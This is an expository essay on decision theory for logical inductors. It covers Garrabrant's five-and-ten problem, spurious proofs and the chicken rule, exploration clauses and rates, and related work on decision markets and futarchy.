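The accounts assume that the deductive process publishes A_n and U_n before the next day's trading. If publication took longer, the enforcing trader's money would be tied up in unsettled contracts. In that case, Garrabrant's construction uses only a subsequence of days, spaced widely enough for the contracts from each day in it to settle before the next one.

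Under the convention about zero prices, a price of exactly 0 for "A_n = 10" would make the agent take the 10, so the enforcing trader has to keep this price slightly above zero. It can do this, for example, by buying a fixed number of shares of "A_n = 10" whenever they cost less than 2^(−n) dollars. The shares turn out worthless, but their total cost is bounded even if the trader buys them every day.

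Nobody would deliberately give such a trader most of the wealth, and William_S, a commenter on Garrabrant's post, asked whether the example represents the fundamental difficulty. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to do something like worst-case analysis, assuming an adversarial trader with enough money. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. The example proves that the criterion does not guarantee good choices, but not how often an inductor with ordinary budgets would choose badly.

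Agents without markets can get stuck in much the same way. *Musings on Exploration* (Appel, 2018) compares the enforcing trader to a result by Leike and Hutter about AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. Simplicity is relative to a universal machine, which is roughly a programming language. With an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI gives high probability to an environment that sends it to "hell" if it departs from one particular string of actions, so it performs that string and never finds out whether departing from it would have led to hell.

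Economists call a related situation self-confirming equilibrium. As Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) explain in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, someone who plays the same strategy in an unchanging environment learns the distribution of its payoffs but not the payoffs of the alternatives. The more such a player dislikes unknown odds, the less attractive the alternatives look, which produces a kind of status quo bias. Garrabrant's agent differs because it has a definite but wrong expectation about the 10, rather than an aversion to unknown odds.

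### Whether the agent prefers the 5

*A Case for LLMs as Self Predictors* (Vazquez Nuñez, 2026) would call the same behaviour a preference. It treats goals as a kind of belief about the future that a predictor acts to make true. On this view, a long-term goal is an inductive bias, a favoured belief so robust that other beliefs adapt to it. An athlete biased towards "I will win an Olympic medal" comes to expect a certain diet and a lot of training. In a logical inductor, the traders with the largest budgets could serve as such biases.

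Vazquez Nuñez has applied this idea to Garrabrant's agent. The algorithm has to list the traders in some order, and earlier traders have more influence on prices. On this reading, an order that makes the agent take the 5 forever amounts to a strong preference for the 5. The formula U_n = A_n/10 then describes the agent's preferences poorly, and a programmer who wants it to take the 10 should change the order.

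One objection is that this recognises only revealed preferences, those inferred from behaviour. Vazquez Nuñez replies that if preferences are a concept for predicting actions, all preferences are revealed preferences. If the revealed preference caused prediction errors inside the inductor, some wealthy trader would be pushing up the probability of the 10 and might eventually win.

In Garrabrant's example, though, the inductor makes no such errors. It correctly predicts that the agent will take the 5 and that the payoff will be 0.5. Bets on the 10 are void because the agent doesn't take it, so the traders who favour the 10 never gain the wealth they would need to win.

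The hypothetical day 4 is also a good test of whether the agent has a preference or a mistaken belief. Someone who prefers $5 to $10 would go back to the $5 after being forced to take the $10 once. Garrabrant's agent would switch to the $10 permanently, as we would expect if it had a false belief about payoffs, because a single payoff of 1 would bankrupt the trader keeping its expectation low. An observer who never intervened couldn't tell the difference, so the preference reading describes the agent's behaviour as long as nothing disturbs it.

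Reordering the traders doesn't help much either. It works in this example because we know that 10 is more than 5. But an agent is useful mainly when its programmer doesn't know the best option, and then the programmer can't tell which order to choose. Vazquez Nuñez also concedes that traders don't yet give a fully satisfying account of inductive biases, but attributes this to a technical feature of the algorithm that may be fixable.

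### Actions never taken and actions rarely taken

An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code has a cruder version of the problem. It knows which action it will take, so it gives every other action probability 0. The probability of an outcome given one of those other actions is then 0/0, which is undefined, as Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A logical inductor usually avoids dividing by zero because it still gives each untaken action a small price. But the conditional probability is then a ratio of two tiny prices, which can be almost anything.

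Conditioning a logical inductor produces another logical inductor, but this theorem puts no constraint on prices conditioned on an action the agent never takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version for sequences, in which the day-n prices are conditioned on the first n sentences. Suppose these sentences are "A_1 = 10", "A_2 = 10" and so on, but the agent takes the 5 every day. The conditioned prices then form a logical inductor for an inconsistent theory. Once the deductive process for that theory has published the contradiction, no truth assignment remains under which a trader could profit, so any prices satisfy the criterion.

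If the agent sometimes takes the 10, some of the contracts settle, which helps. But if it does so rarely, the conditional expectation can still be inaccurate for a different reason. It is roughly the expected value of a quantity that equals U_n if the agent takes the 10 and 0 otherwise, divided by the price of "A_n = 10". When that price is small, a small error in the expected value becomes a large error in the conditional expectation.

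Suppose the numerator is too low by 0.0006. Since the 10 pays 1, the correct numerator equals the denominator.

- If the price of "A_n = 10" is 0.5, the agent computes 0.4994/0.5 = 0.9988.
- If the price is 0.01, it computes 0.0094/0.01 = 0.94.
- If the price is 0.001, it computes 0.0004/0.001 = 0.4, which is below 0.5, so it takes the 5.

In general, the agent goes wrong once the numerator is too low by more than half the price of "A_n = 10".

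Appel makes this point with a theorem from Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), which studies how a reasoner with limited computing power should estimate answers it can't work out exactly. An optimal estimator is, roughly, an efficient algorithm whose average error no other efficient algorithm can substantially reduce. Suppose one optimal estimator estimates whether a property holds, and another estimates a quantity that equals f where the property holds and 0 elsewhere. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives an optimal estimator for f among the cases where the property holds. However, the division multiplies the errors by 1/p, where p is the probability that the property holds, so they grow a thousandfold if it holds in one case in a thousand. Kosoy's estimators are not logical inductors, but the agent's conditional expectation is a ratio of the same form, so its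 errors also grow when the condition is improbable.

More time corrects the estimates for rare actions, but not necessarily for actions the agent never takes. If the agent keeps taking the 10 on about one day in a thousand, the denominator stays near 0.001 while the inductor's errors shrink towards zero, so the fraction eventually becomes accurate. If the agent never takes the 10, the denominator also shrinks towards zero, and the fraction may stay wrong forever.

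Wrong expectations about actions an agent doesn't take are often harmless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows that she will take $10 over $5. Asked what would happen if she took the $5, she might think "I'd have to be blind!" The answer is absurd, but it makes the $5 look bad, so she still takes the $10. The formal agent goes wrong because its absurd expectation is about the better option.

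### The same failure with proofs

Agents that use proofs instead of probabilities to evaluate their options can fail in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a $5 and a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes the 5 it gets x dollars, and if it takes the 10 it gets y dollars", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5.

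Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets $0". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Then a long enough search finds it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
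4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The proof system that the agent uses can carry out this reasoning itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they use the term "spurious counterfactual" for the same problem in settings that rely less on proof. Every step of the proof is valid. P is true, but only because the agent won't take the 10. The mistake is in the agent's design, which treats P as information about what taking the 10 would pay.

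The agent can fail even if it doesn't take the 10 by default. Suppose it instead accepts any proof about what both actions lead to, and takes the action with the better outcome. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the correct payoffs are very easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the environment becomes more complicated. If we replace the environment with an equivalent one whose behaviour is harder to work out, the shortest proof is a spurious one that avoids the complications. The order of the search then determines what the agent does, much as the traders' budgets do in a logical inductor.

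The standard fix is the chicken rule: if the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Step 1 of the argument then fails. To show that the agent takes the 5 after finding a proof of P, the system must first show that the chicken rule doesn't make the agent take the 10, which means ruling out a proof that the agent won't take the 10. This is roughly as hard as proving the system's own consistency, which Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't do.

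In a sound proof system the rule never triggers, because if the system proved that the agent wouldn't take the 10, the agent would take it and make the proven statement false. Appel describes the rule's effect as an implicit exploration step, and a commenter on Appel's essay adds that the exploration never needs to occur, although the agent can't know this. How the agent would respond to such a proof affects how well it can reason when it sees none.

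The threat of the chicken rule alone can't give a logical inductor this benefit. A proof that the agent won't take the 10 either exists or doesn't, and the threat is enough to keep it from existing. The inductor's price for "A_n = 10" can instead move gradually towards 0, and the enforcing trader loses money only when the agent actually takes the 10.

### Relying on proved facts

Another commenter on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it, noted that some idealised proof-based agents don't need the chicken rule, such as an agent with a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program eventually stops. This suggested to cousin_it that the untaken-action problem arises because logical inductors are approximations, rather than from the ideal they approximate.

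Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability can fix the five-and-ten problem. The fix requires the prices to obey propositional logic exactly on each day and to equal 1 for every sentence that the deductive process has already proved.

For example, the sentence "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a very short proof. When this sentence has price 1, "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" must have price 0, so the whole price of "A_n = 10" belongs to the case where U_n is 1. However small that price is, the conditional expectation is exactly 1, and the enforcing trader can't change it. In the same way, the expectation for the 5 is about 0.5, so the agent takes the 10. An ordinary logical inductor only has to bring the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" close to 0, so the conditional expectation can still be far from 1 when the price of "A_n = 10" is also close to 0.

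Eisenstat offered this as an illustration, since the main reason to use a logical inductor is to handle problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from earlier cases instead.

A small change to the problem brings the failure back. Let the 10 pay 1 if some slow program outputs 0 on input n, and nothing otherwise, and suppose that the program always outputs 0 but nobody has proved this. The inductor still learns to price "the program outputs 0" near 1, say at 0.9995. Let the price of "A_n = 10" be 0.0005. The prices can then put the whole remaining doubt about the program into the case where the agent takes the 10:

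| | Program outputs 0 | Program outputs something else |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the 5 | 0.9995 | 0 |
| Agent takes the 10 | 0 | 0.0005 |

These prices are consistent with propositional logic and with the proved link between the program's output and the payoff. Each is within 0.0005 of the truth. Yet the expected payoff conditional on taking the 10 is 0, so the agent takes the 5. An enforcing trader can maintain such prices indefinitely if the 0.0005 margin shrinks quickly enough from day to day, because its total losses are then bounded.

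### Insisting that every action is possible

William_S suggested keeping the agent's rule and adding traders at each decision, with enough money to keep the price of every action above some minimum ε. Each decision would then start from the belief that the agent might take any action, and William_S hoped this would make the enforcing trader lose its wealth.

Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work, because the enforcing trader can lose money only if the agent takes the 10. In the toy market, raising the price of "A_n = 10" to 0.1 wouldn't change the first three rows of the table. The agent would still take the 5, and the contracts on the 10 would still be void.

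The added traders would also lose money on this belief indefinitely. If they held the price of "A_n = 10" at 0.1 while the agent always took the 5, another trader could sell one share a day, wait for it to settle and keep 10 cents each time. That trader would exploit the market, so the prices would no longer form a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices stay positive in the limit, but only for sentences that the theory can't refute. Their proof uses a trader with $1 to spend, which buys a share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell to 0 in the limit, the trader could collect an unlimited number of shares for its dollar, each of which might still be worth $1. The proof doesn't cover "A_n = 10", because running the agent's program for day n refutes it.

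Uncertainty about hardware doesn't solve the problem either. An agent may know its source code perfectly and still be unsure that its circuits will execute it, so no action has probability exactly 0. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, and many other bad consequences would follow. The conditional expectation for going right is now well defined, but it is low because it describes what happens to broken agents. If this reasoning is why the agent always goes left, the reasoning is mistaken. Proof-based agents can often still find the spurious proof under uncertainty. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%.

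In a logical inductor, the price of "A_n = 10" can stay above some fixed minimum only if the agent takes the 10 on infinitely many days. On those days, contracts on the 10 settle and the enforcing trader has to pay.

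## Adding exploration that the inductor cannot foresee

To give those contracts a chance to settle, Garrabrant puts a new rule in front of the agent's comparison of conditional expectations. The rule uses a small fixed number ε, such as 0.05. On day n the agent goes down this list and obeys the first line whose condition holds:

- take the 5 if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε;
- take the 10 if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε;
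- take the 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10);
- otherwise take the 10.

The two lines about prices are the exploration clause, and ε is the exploration rate. With ε = 0.05, the agent takes an action whenever the inductor assigns less than 5% probability to the agent taking it.

The clause is the threshold program placed inside an agent. Suppose an enforcing trader keeps the comparison in favour of the 5. The agent then takes the 10 only if the price of "A_n = 10" is below ε, so "A_n = 10" is a diagonal sentence with p = ε, and its price tends to ε. If the comparison favours the 10 instead, the same holds for "A_n = 5". In both cases, the inductor treats the action that the comparison rejects as if it depended on a coin that comes up with probability ε. (If ε is less than one half, the two price conditions can't both hold once the inductor has learned that the two prices add up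 to about 1.)

### Why exploration never stops

With a fixed ε, the agent never stops exploring, even after the inductor has learned what both actions pay. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the agent takes the 5 for the last time on day 1,000. After that, the price of "A_n = 5" must be at least 5 cents every day, since a lower price would make the agent take the 5, but the sentence is false every day. A trader could sell one share for at least 5 cents, wait for the deductive process to publish that the agent took the 10, and then sell another. It would never risk more than 95 cents at a time, and its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the agent must take the 5 infinitely often. By the same argument, it takes the 10 infinitely often.

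The agent also cannot just threaten to explore, as a proof-based agent can with the chicken rule. If it never carried out the threat, the trader who sells at 5 cents would drive the price down.

The clause also keeps the price of each action above 0.04, or any other number less than ε, on all but finitely many days. A trader like the low buyer of diagonal sentences would profit from any lower price, because the agent would then take the action and the shares would pay $1. The traders that William_S wanted to add would have had to keep these prices up at a loss, but here the agent's behaviour makes the shares worth buying.

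With this floor, the agent can safely divide by the price of an action. The inductor's errors in the numerator shrink towards zero, and dividing by a price above 0.04 multiplies them by less than 25. In the example of the slow program, a remaining doubt of 0.0005 was enough to reduce the expected payoff of the 10 to 0. If "A_n = 10" has a price of at least 0.04, the same doubt can lower the expected payoff by at most 0.0005/0.04 = 0.0125, so the expected payoff stays above 0.98. In the plain five-and-ten problem, the conditional expectations tend to 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10. From some day on, the 10 always has the higher conditional expectation, and the agent takes the 5 only when it explores.

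### What exploration costs the enforcing trader

The toy market with $99 on one side and $1 on the other shows how the prices get corrected. Suppose the enforcing trader now stakes only a tenth of its wealth each day on contracts on the 10, and the other traders stake a tenth of theirs. Their orders match at a price equal to the other traders' share of the total wealth, so the price starts at 1 cent. On days when the agent takes the 5, the contracts are void and nobody's wealth changes. Each time the agent explores the 10, the contracts pay $1 and the enforcing trader loses its stake.

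| Times the agent has taken the 10 | Enforcing trader's wealth | Other traders' wealth | E_n(U_n given 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $99.00 | $1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | $89.10 | $10.90 | 0.11 |
| 3 | $72.17 | $27.83 | 0.28 |
| 5 | $58.46 | $41.54 | 0.42 |
| 7 | $47.35 | $52.65 | 0.53 |

After seven explorations, the expectation for the 10 passes 0.5 and the comparison favors the 10. If the agent explores on about one day in twenty, seven explorations take around 140 days. From then on the agent takes the 10 on most days, and the enforcing trader loses a tenth of its remaining wealth each time. A richer or more cautious trader would last longer, but it could not win the money back.

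Garrabrant states that, in the five-and-ten problem, the days on which the agent takes the 5 have lower density at most ε. The lower density is defined using the proportion of the first n days on which the agent took the 5. It is the smallest number that this proportion gets arbitrarily close to for infinitely many n.

The bound follows from the inductor's guarantee about diagonal sentences. Once the comparison always favours the 10, "A_n = 5" is a diagonal sentence with p = ε, so the proportion of days on which it is true has ε as a limit point. The lower density is the smallest limit point, so it can't be larger than ε.

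As with other diagonal sentences, the proportion need not settle at ε. If it settles at 5%, the agent earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975 a day on average. An agent that never explored could earn 0.5 a day forever.

### Why a schedule would not work

A simpler agent could explore on a fixed schedule, for instance by taking the 10 every twentieth day. It would try the 10 about as often, but the enforcing trader could survive. The inductor would soon learn the schedule and price "A_n = 10" near 1 on scheduled days and near 0 on all others. The enforcing trader would bet against the 10 only on unscheduled days, when the agent takes the 5 and the contracts are void. So the agent would keep taking the 5 on nineteen days out of twenty.

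A person in this position would reason that the 10 probably pays the same on day 21 as it did on day 20. Some traders bet on this too, but their contracts for day 21 never settle, so being right doesn't make them richer. On day 20, the inductor has the opposite problem, because it predicts that the agent will take the 10 and its expectation for the 5 can be anything. *Predictable Exploration* gives this as the main obstacle to exploring with an easily predicted source. If the agent can predict which action it will take, its conditional expectations for the other actions are not guaranteed to be good, or even well defined.

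The enforcing trader can't use the same method against the exploration clause. It can read the price of "A_n = 10" before betting, but it can't bet normally when that price is just above ε and stay out of the market when it is just below. Its orders must vary continuously with prices, and the price ends up within 2^(−n) of ε, so it places almost the same order on either side. Nor can the trader avoid exploration by picking its days with some other efficient rule, such as betting only on even-numbered days. On any infinite set of days that such a rule picks, the proportion of days on which the agent explores has ε as a limit point, so the agent explores infinitely often on those days too.

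According to a well-known argument, choosing at random never helps, because the expected payoff of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' payoffs and so can't be higher than that of the best option. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) examines this argument and its assumptions, one of which is that the state of the world doesn't depend on which strategy the agent has chosen. This assumption fails, for example, in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your strategy before moving, where randomizing is clearly better. Traders in a logical inductor are like this opponent because they can work out any easily computed exploration schedule in advance and bet accordingly. The accuracy of the agent's expectations therefore depends on whether the traders can foresee its exploration.

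*Predictable Exploration* also describes a drawback of unpredictable exploration. The agent learns what happens when it takes an action by surprise, and this may differ from what would happen if others expected the action.

### Using an outside coin

A programmer could instead attach a physical coin that lands heads with probability ε. Whenever the coin lands heads, the agent takes the action it would otherwise reject. The original definition of a logical inductor doesn't allow this, because the inductor's deductive process has to be computable and no program computes the results of coin tosses.

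Garrabrant uses random bits in another problem and notes that the definition is easy to extend. One way is to add a symbol S to the formal language, with S(n) true if the nth toss lands heads, and have the deductive process publish either S(n) or its negation on day n. The definition of a trader must also change, because traders in the original definition don't receive the published sentences and can't compute past coin tosses. In the new definition, a trader's strategy for day n takes as input everything published up to day n − 1. It counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in n plus the total length of those sentences. The deductive process must publish the nth toss only after the market sets its prices for day n. Otherwise the inductor's prices would reflect whether the agent was about to explore, and the problem with the schedule would return.

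To correct the conditional expectations, the agent only needs exploration that efficient traders can't predict, which the exploration clause provides. Icard points out that a device can have some of the standard properties of a randomizing device without having the others. A coin is more thoroughly random than the clause, since it obeys the law of large numbers and no amount of computing power helps to predict it.

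The clause also has advantages over a coin. The agent remains an ordinary deterministic program, and its randomness takes almost no extra computation, because it has to compute the day's prices anyway. It also explores only when necessary. Suppose the better action changes from day to day in a way the inductor can't predict, so the price of each action stays near one half. The agent already takes both actions often, so the clause never fires, whereas an agent with a coin would still act against its own comparison on a fraction ε of days.

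### Markets of human forecasters

Researchers have found that markets of human forecasters also need random choices. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. In these markets, traders forecast the outcome of each option, the decision maker picks an option after seeing the forecasts, and all bets on the other options are void. These bets are the same conditional contracts that the enforcing trader abuses.

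*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how such a market can reward lying. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast probability of profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but believes the probability for solar is 1/3. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast's quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to the actual outcome minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities.

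If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the report has not improved the wind forecast. If the expert gives the honest figure for solar but claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse option, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proved when a market can avoid this. A scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for every expert who cares only about the score for their current forecast if and only if the decision maker gives every option a positive probability, whatever the forecasts are.

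To see why this is necessary, suppose the company will certainly not choose solar, and two experts disagree only about solar. Solar never affects the score, so any given report has the same expected score for both experts. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

To show that positive probabilities are sufficient, Chen and colleagues divide each score by the probability of the option that the company took. An option with probability 0.1 counts one time in ten, but its score is ten times as large. On average, the expert earns as much as if the company tried every option and scored every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question per exam. If the assistant might grade any question, and divides the grade by that question's chance of selection, students have no reason to neglect any question.

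Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The expert's lie about wind would lower the quality of the wind forecast by 0.32 on average. The expected earnings are then:

| The company's method | Honest report | False report about wind |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better forecast, ordinary scores | 0 | 0.22 |
| Takes it with probability 0.9, ordinary scores | 0.02 | 0.17 |
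| Takes it with probability 0.9, scores divided by the option's probability | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Randomizing without changing the scores means that lying still benefits the expert, because the lie makes the company more likely to choose solar, where the expert has something to gain. With the changed scores, the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice and loses by making the wind forecast less accurate.

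Because the score is divided by the option's probability, the market must pay a thousand times the ordinary score when an option with probability 0.001 comes up. Chen and colleagues proved that the decision maker's possible loss is unbounded if some option's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. The agent's conditional expectations have a similar weakness when the price of an action is small.

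The theorem is about experts who choose their forecasts to earn money. It doesn't apply directly to a logical inductor, whose traders follow fixed strategies and grow richer or poorer. Human markets also have a trust problem, because Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would keep a promise to occasionally hire the developer whom the forecasts rate as slower. Their 2014 article notes that experts need only believe that the decision maker will randomize and score them properly. The agent with an exploration clause doesn't need to make such a promise, because the exploration is part of its code.

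### The 2025 debate on conditional markets

In 2025 a dispute broke out over whether such markets can guide decisions without randomization. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that they can't. (Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision markets.) In Dynomight's main example, the market will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, and a contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with 59% probability, or always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B's contract. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the market will flip it, and the contract will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, the price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

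Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts solves the problem if a low enough price voids the bets. The proof uses two beliefs that differ only about what would happen in cases where the bets are void, much as Chen and colleagues use two experts who disagree only about the untested option.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replied that this bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before the decision is made. His remedy is to decide immediately after the prices form, and to treat "wait and decide later" as one of the options. He also accepts that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. Bolton Bailey ran an actual market based on the two coins, and people bid coin B far above coin A. But a day before closing, the organisers revealed what coin B was, and the prices at the close were sound.

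Garrabrant's original agent already meets Hanson's condition, since it acts on the same day's prices and no new information arrives in between. It can still take the 5 forever, so meeting the condition doesn't remove the need for exploration. A commenter on Dynomight's essay suggested that human markets have a similar problem, in that a rich enough manipulator might push the market towards a bad option indefinitely, because bets on the rejected options never settle and better-informed traders can't win the manipulator's money.

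*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes a form of randomization that causes few bad decisions. The decision maker voids the whole market 99.9% of the time and can then act on its prices. The other 0.1% of the time, the decision maker takes a random action and lets the bets on it settle. Traders therefore have to forecast what each action would do if it were chosen at random. To give them enough incentive, someone must put about a thousand times as much money into the market, and commenters disagreed about how much that would actually cost.

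*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that such a market would be cheap to manipulate. Suppose two firms compete for a government contract. Officials choose a firm at random 1% of the time, and bets settle only then. Otherwise, they choose the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time. The worse firm can bid up its own price. Its bets settle only when it is chosen at random, which happens 0.5% of the time, but its high price wins it the contract 79.2% of the time. It could therefore risk up to 0.792/0.005, or about 158, times the value of the contract and still expect to break even.

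This objection is serious for human markets, but it depends on the firm earning money outside the market. A trader in a logical inductor can profit from the agent's action only through its own bets. An enforcing trader that keeps the 10 looking bad has no contract to win, and it loses part of its wealth whenever the agent explores.

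## Setting the exploration rate

An agent that explores forever at a fixed rate keeps losing utility. In the five-and-ten problem with ε = 0.02, Garrabrant's agent takes the 5 on roughly one day in fifty and loses half a unit of utility each time, so its average loss is about 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 a day. The loss grows with the number of options because the exploration clause applies to each rejected action separately. With ten options and the same ε, the agent would explore on about 18% of days.

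A smaller ε reduces this cost, but bad prices then take longer to correct. In the toy market where traders stake a tenth of their wealth, the enforcing trader lost control of the price after seven explorations of the 10. The expected wait for seven explorations is 7/ε days:

| ε | Average daily loss once prices are right | Expected days until the seventh exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 140 |
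| 0.02 | 0.01 | 350 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 7,000 |

No fixed ε brings the average loss to zero. The natural remedy is a rate ε_n that falls as the days go by.

### Enough exploration, but not too much

A falling rate has to meet two demands. The agent must explore often enough to bankrupt any enforcing trader, and rarely enough that the share of days on which it explores tends to zero. (Even a vanishing share is too much if a single exploration can do irreversible damage, but in the five-and-ten problem each choice affects only one day.)

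The same tension arises outside logical induction. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied agents that start with no knowledge of their environment, which can be any deterministic computable one. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if it plays optimally in the limit, and weakly asymptotically optimal if it plays optimally on average in the limit. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, but a weakly optimal one may explore forever, less and less often.

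For any computable way of discounting future rewards, they proved that no agent is strongly optimal in every such environment. Suppose that "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". Now change the environment so that a long enough run of "down" after that point leads to a payoff of 1 a day. The agent sees the same payoffs as before, so it never makes such a run and never finds the better payoff.

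The weaker standard is sometimes attainable. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting, in which each day counts for a fixed fraction of the day before. No computable agent can do the same, since a computable environment could run the agent's program and reward only the action it doesn't take. If the discount function makes the agent look further ahead as it ages, no agent can be weakly optimal, even an uncomputable one. Garrabrant's agent has an easier task because it considers only the current day's reward, and the claims about it are limited to particular problems such as the five-and-ten problem. But the best it can achieve is also a vanishing share of mistakes.

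### Rates that fall too quickly

To see how much exploration a given rate produces, we assume for now that on day n the agent tosses an outside coin and explores if it lands heads, which happens with probability ε_n.

An exploration rate of 2^(−n) on day n is too low. The expected total number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, but the expected number from day 11 onwards is only about 0.001. An enforcing trader that still has most of the wealth after ten days therefore has a 99.9% chance of never losing money on its later bets against the 10.

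A rate of 1/n looks much better. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with independent tosses the agent explores infinitely often with probability 1. It also explores less and less often. In the first million days it explores about 14 times and gives up about 7 units of utility in total, whereas at a fixed rate of 0.02 it would give up about 10,000. An enforcing trader that bets against the 10 every day will lose again and again.

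The trader can survive by betting less often. If it bets only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the exploration rates on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. If it waits until day 1,024 to begin, the expected total number of explorations on its betting days is about 0.002. The agent then very probably takes the 5 on every power-of-two day from then on.

Correct prices on the other days don't prevent this. The enforcing trader doesn't trade on those days, so traders that correctly predict the payoff of taking the 10 can't win its money. When it trades again on the next power of two, it has as much money as before.

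Only nineteen of the first million days are powers of two (counting from day 2), so these mistakes hardly affect the agent's average payoff. They matter if the stakes are higher on those days. For example, an agent might face one large decision for every thousand small ones, and a trader could corrupt only the large ones.

A rate that falls more slowly has the same problem on a sparser set of days. With ε_n = 1/log₂ n, the rates on the powers of two are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is enough exploration because their sum is infinite. But on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each number is the square of the one before, the rates are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which sum to only 1.

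### Thresholds that traders can compute

Garrabrant showed that the same thing happens without a coin when the agent uses the plain exploration clause with a threshold ε_n that tends to zero and is quick to compute.

Because the threshold is easy to compute, traders can find the first day on which it is below 1/2, then the next day on which it is below 1/4, then one on which it is below 1/8, and so on. The thresholds on these days add up to less than 1. In Garrabrant's own example, the threshold is 1/n and a very fast-growing function picks out the days. Three traders can then keep the agent from ever taking the 10 on the chosen days:

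- The enforcing trader has most of the wealth and holds E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) at 0.
- A price supporter holds the price of "A_n = 10" slightly above ε_n, so the exploration clause doesn't fire.
- An expectation supporter holds E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) slightly above 0, so the comparison favours the 5.

The enforcing trader loses nothing, because its contracts are void. The price supporter buys shares that turn out worthless, but they are so cheap that buying one on every chosen day costs little more than $1 in total. In the five-and-ten problem, the expectation supporter loses nothing, because the 5 does pay 0.5. If the 5 paid nothing, the supporter would have to overpay slightly, but it could bound its total losses by shrinking the overpayments. The agent would then take a worthless action on every chosen day.

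Other traders can sell to the price supporter, but they can't exploit the market this way. A trader who sells one share on each chosen day risks nearly $1 each time and earns little more than $1 in total. To earn an unlimited amount, the trader would have to sell ever larger numbers of shares and risk ever larger losses. But with a fixed ε of 0.02, each share would cost the price supporter at least 2 cents, and the price supporter would eventually run out of money.

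### A separate rate for each set of days

Garrabrant's solution reserves some exploration for every set of days that a trader could pick in advance. It lists every set X of days for which an efficient program can decide whether a given day belongs to X, and gives each set a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. A computer can do this by spreading the weights over programs that provably run in polynomial time. Some of the listed sets will be finite, which does no harm.

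For each set X and day n, let X_n be 1/k if n is the kth member of X, and 0 if n is not in X. On day n the agent explores with probability

ε_n = Σ p(X) X_n,

where the sum runs over all the listed sets.

Suppose the set of all days has weight 0.5, the even days have weight 0.2 and the powers of two, starting from 2, have weight 0.01. These sets contribute the following amounts to the exploration rate:

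| Day | All days | Even days | Powers of two | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 0.00049 | 0 | 0 | 0.00049 |
| 1,024 | 0.00049 | 0.00039 | 0.00100 | 0.00188 |
| 1,026 | 0.00049 | 0.00039 | 0 | 0.00088 |

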